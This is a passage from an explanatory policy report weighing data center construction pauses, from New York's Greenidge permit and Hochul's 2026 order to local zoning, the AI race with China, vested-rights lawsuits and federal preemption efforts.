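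A year after the pause expired, the DEC gave Greenidge a new air permit on the condition that it cut emissions, according to WRVO's *Cryptominers in Finger Lakes region will get a new air permit* (2025). The department had previously denied the permit, but the plant kept running while it appealed, according to Sierra Club's *DEC Approves Seneca Lake Bitcoin Mining Permit, Hochul's Environmental Backsliding Detailed* (2025). Opponents of pauses can point out that the DEC obtained the emission cuts through its ordinary permit process, as they would recommend, while supporters can reply that the plant operated for years before the dispute ended.

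Hochul's 2026 order ties the end of the pause to the study, which avoids one weakness of the 2022 law but means that a late study would prolong the pause. The crypto study took 30 months to reach a draft. At that pace, a draft on data centers would appear in January 2029. A different agency is leading the new study and is under more political pressure to finish it, so a delay that long is far from certain.

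### Should towns decide?

A statewide pause overrides both towns that want a data center and towns whose officials approve one against residents' wishes. Supporters of local control say residents know best whether the tax revenue is worth the noise and lost land. JLARC's findings give some reason to doubt this. A third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, partly because local zoning did not treat them as industrial or officials granted exceptions. Some local governments were also unsure whether their zoning could limit the noise.

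A state could fix the uncertainty about noise without a pause by giving local governments clear authority over it. It is harder to protect residents from officials who use their authority badly, though residents can vote them out. Virginia's three largest data center markets have changed or are considering changing their zoning rules in response to complaints.

Electricity costs cross county lines, so a state can set rules for those costs and let towns choose the sites. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner praises South Dakota for taking this approach instead of a pause. Urwin (2026) notes in *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* that technology companies have long complained about different laws in different places. They would not want a statewide pause, even though it would give them one rule within a state.

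### Competition with China

President Trump condemned New York's pause the day after Hochul ordered it and said her reasons were political (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). The Washington Examiner piece says the United States has 54 percent of the world's hyperscale data centers and that every month of delay pushes investment abroad. It quotes Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat: "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China."

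This objection conflicts with the warning that projects will move to the next state. If they do, the United States keeps the data centers but loses time, which could matter because developers may have to start again on permits and a grid connection at the new site. But chips, transformers and turbines are scarce, and projects elsewhere in the country can use the ones a paused project does not need. A pause in Vermont or Maine would do almost no harm nationally.

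A national pause, or a long one in Virginia or in many states at once, could slow the country's AI companies considerably. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has called for a national pause, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. Urwin warns that delays could postpone more advanced AI products and make it harder for companies to justify what they have spent.

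Some supporters of a pause would welcome that delay. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop data center projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI regulation. They disagree with Fetterman about whether AI should advance this fast, and studies of water or electricity rates won't resolve that disagreement.

### Legal limits

In many states, a developer who has a valid permit and has spent heavily in reliance on it gains a "vested right" to finish under the old rules. The details differ by state, and courts may have to decide how much approval and spending is enough. In North Carolina, ECO TIP West sued Chatham County over a 12-month pause that blocked its 750 MW project. The company says it invested $11 million and gained vested rights before the pause (North State Journal, *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium*, 2026).

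Most of the state bills reduce this risk by exempting permits already issued. Hochul's order is more open to legal challenge because it freezes pending applications. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists as open questions whether a governor can suspend permit reviews, whether the order amounts to a new regulation adopted without the usual procedure, and whether it treats similar projects differently. Thompson Hine thought lawsuits were likely, though nobody had filed one when it wrote. If Hochul signed the legislature's act, its pause would not depend on her executive powers, but developers could still claim vested rights.

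Cities also depend on powers granted by their states. After San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers, State Senator Paul Bettencourt promised a legal challenge (Hallas, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*, 2026). But in Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), Christian Britschgi doubts that states will override local bans on something as unpopular as data centers, even though they have successfully overridden local limits on housing.

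Congress could try to override the states. In 2025, the House version of the federal budget bill would have blocked state and local laws that restricted AI, including rules on data centers, while allowing laws that made data centers easier to build, according to the Center for American Progress Action. Congress dropped the provision before passing the bill. In December, Trump tried to override state AI laws by executive order, but MultiState notes that federal orders to speed up data centers do not take away states' authority over land use, zoning or utilities.

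Republicans in Congress have since disagreed about data centers. In March 2026, a House committee postponed work on a bill to limit legal challenges to data center permits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). In June, Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania proposed limiting companies' ability to sue towns that reject data centers, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

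In August, Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would forbid the federal government to override state or local decisions on where to build data centers, except on federal land.
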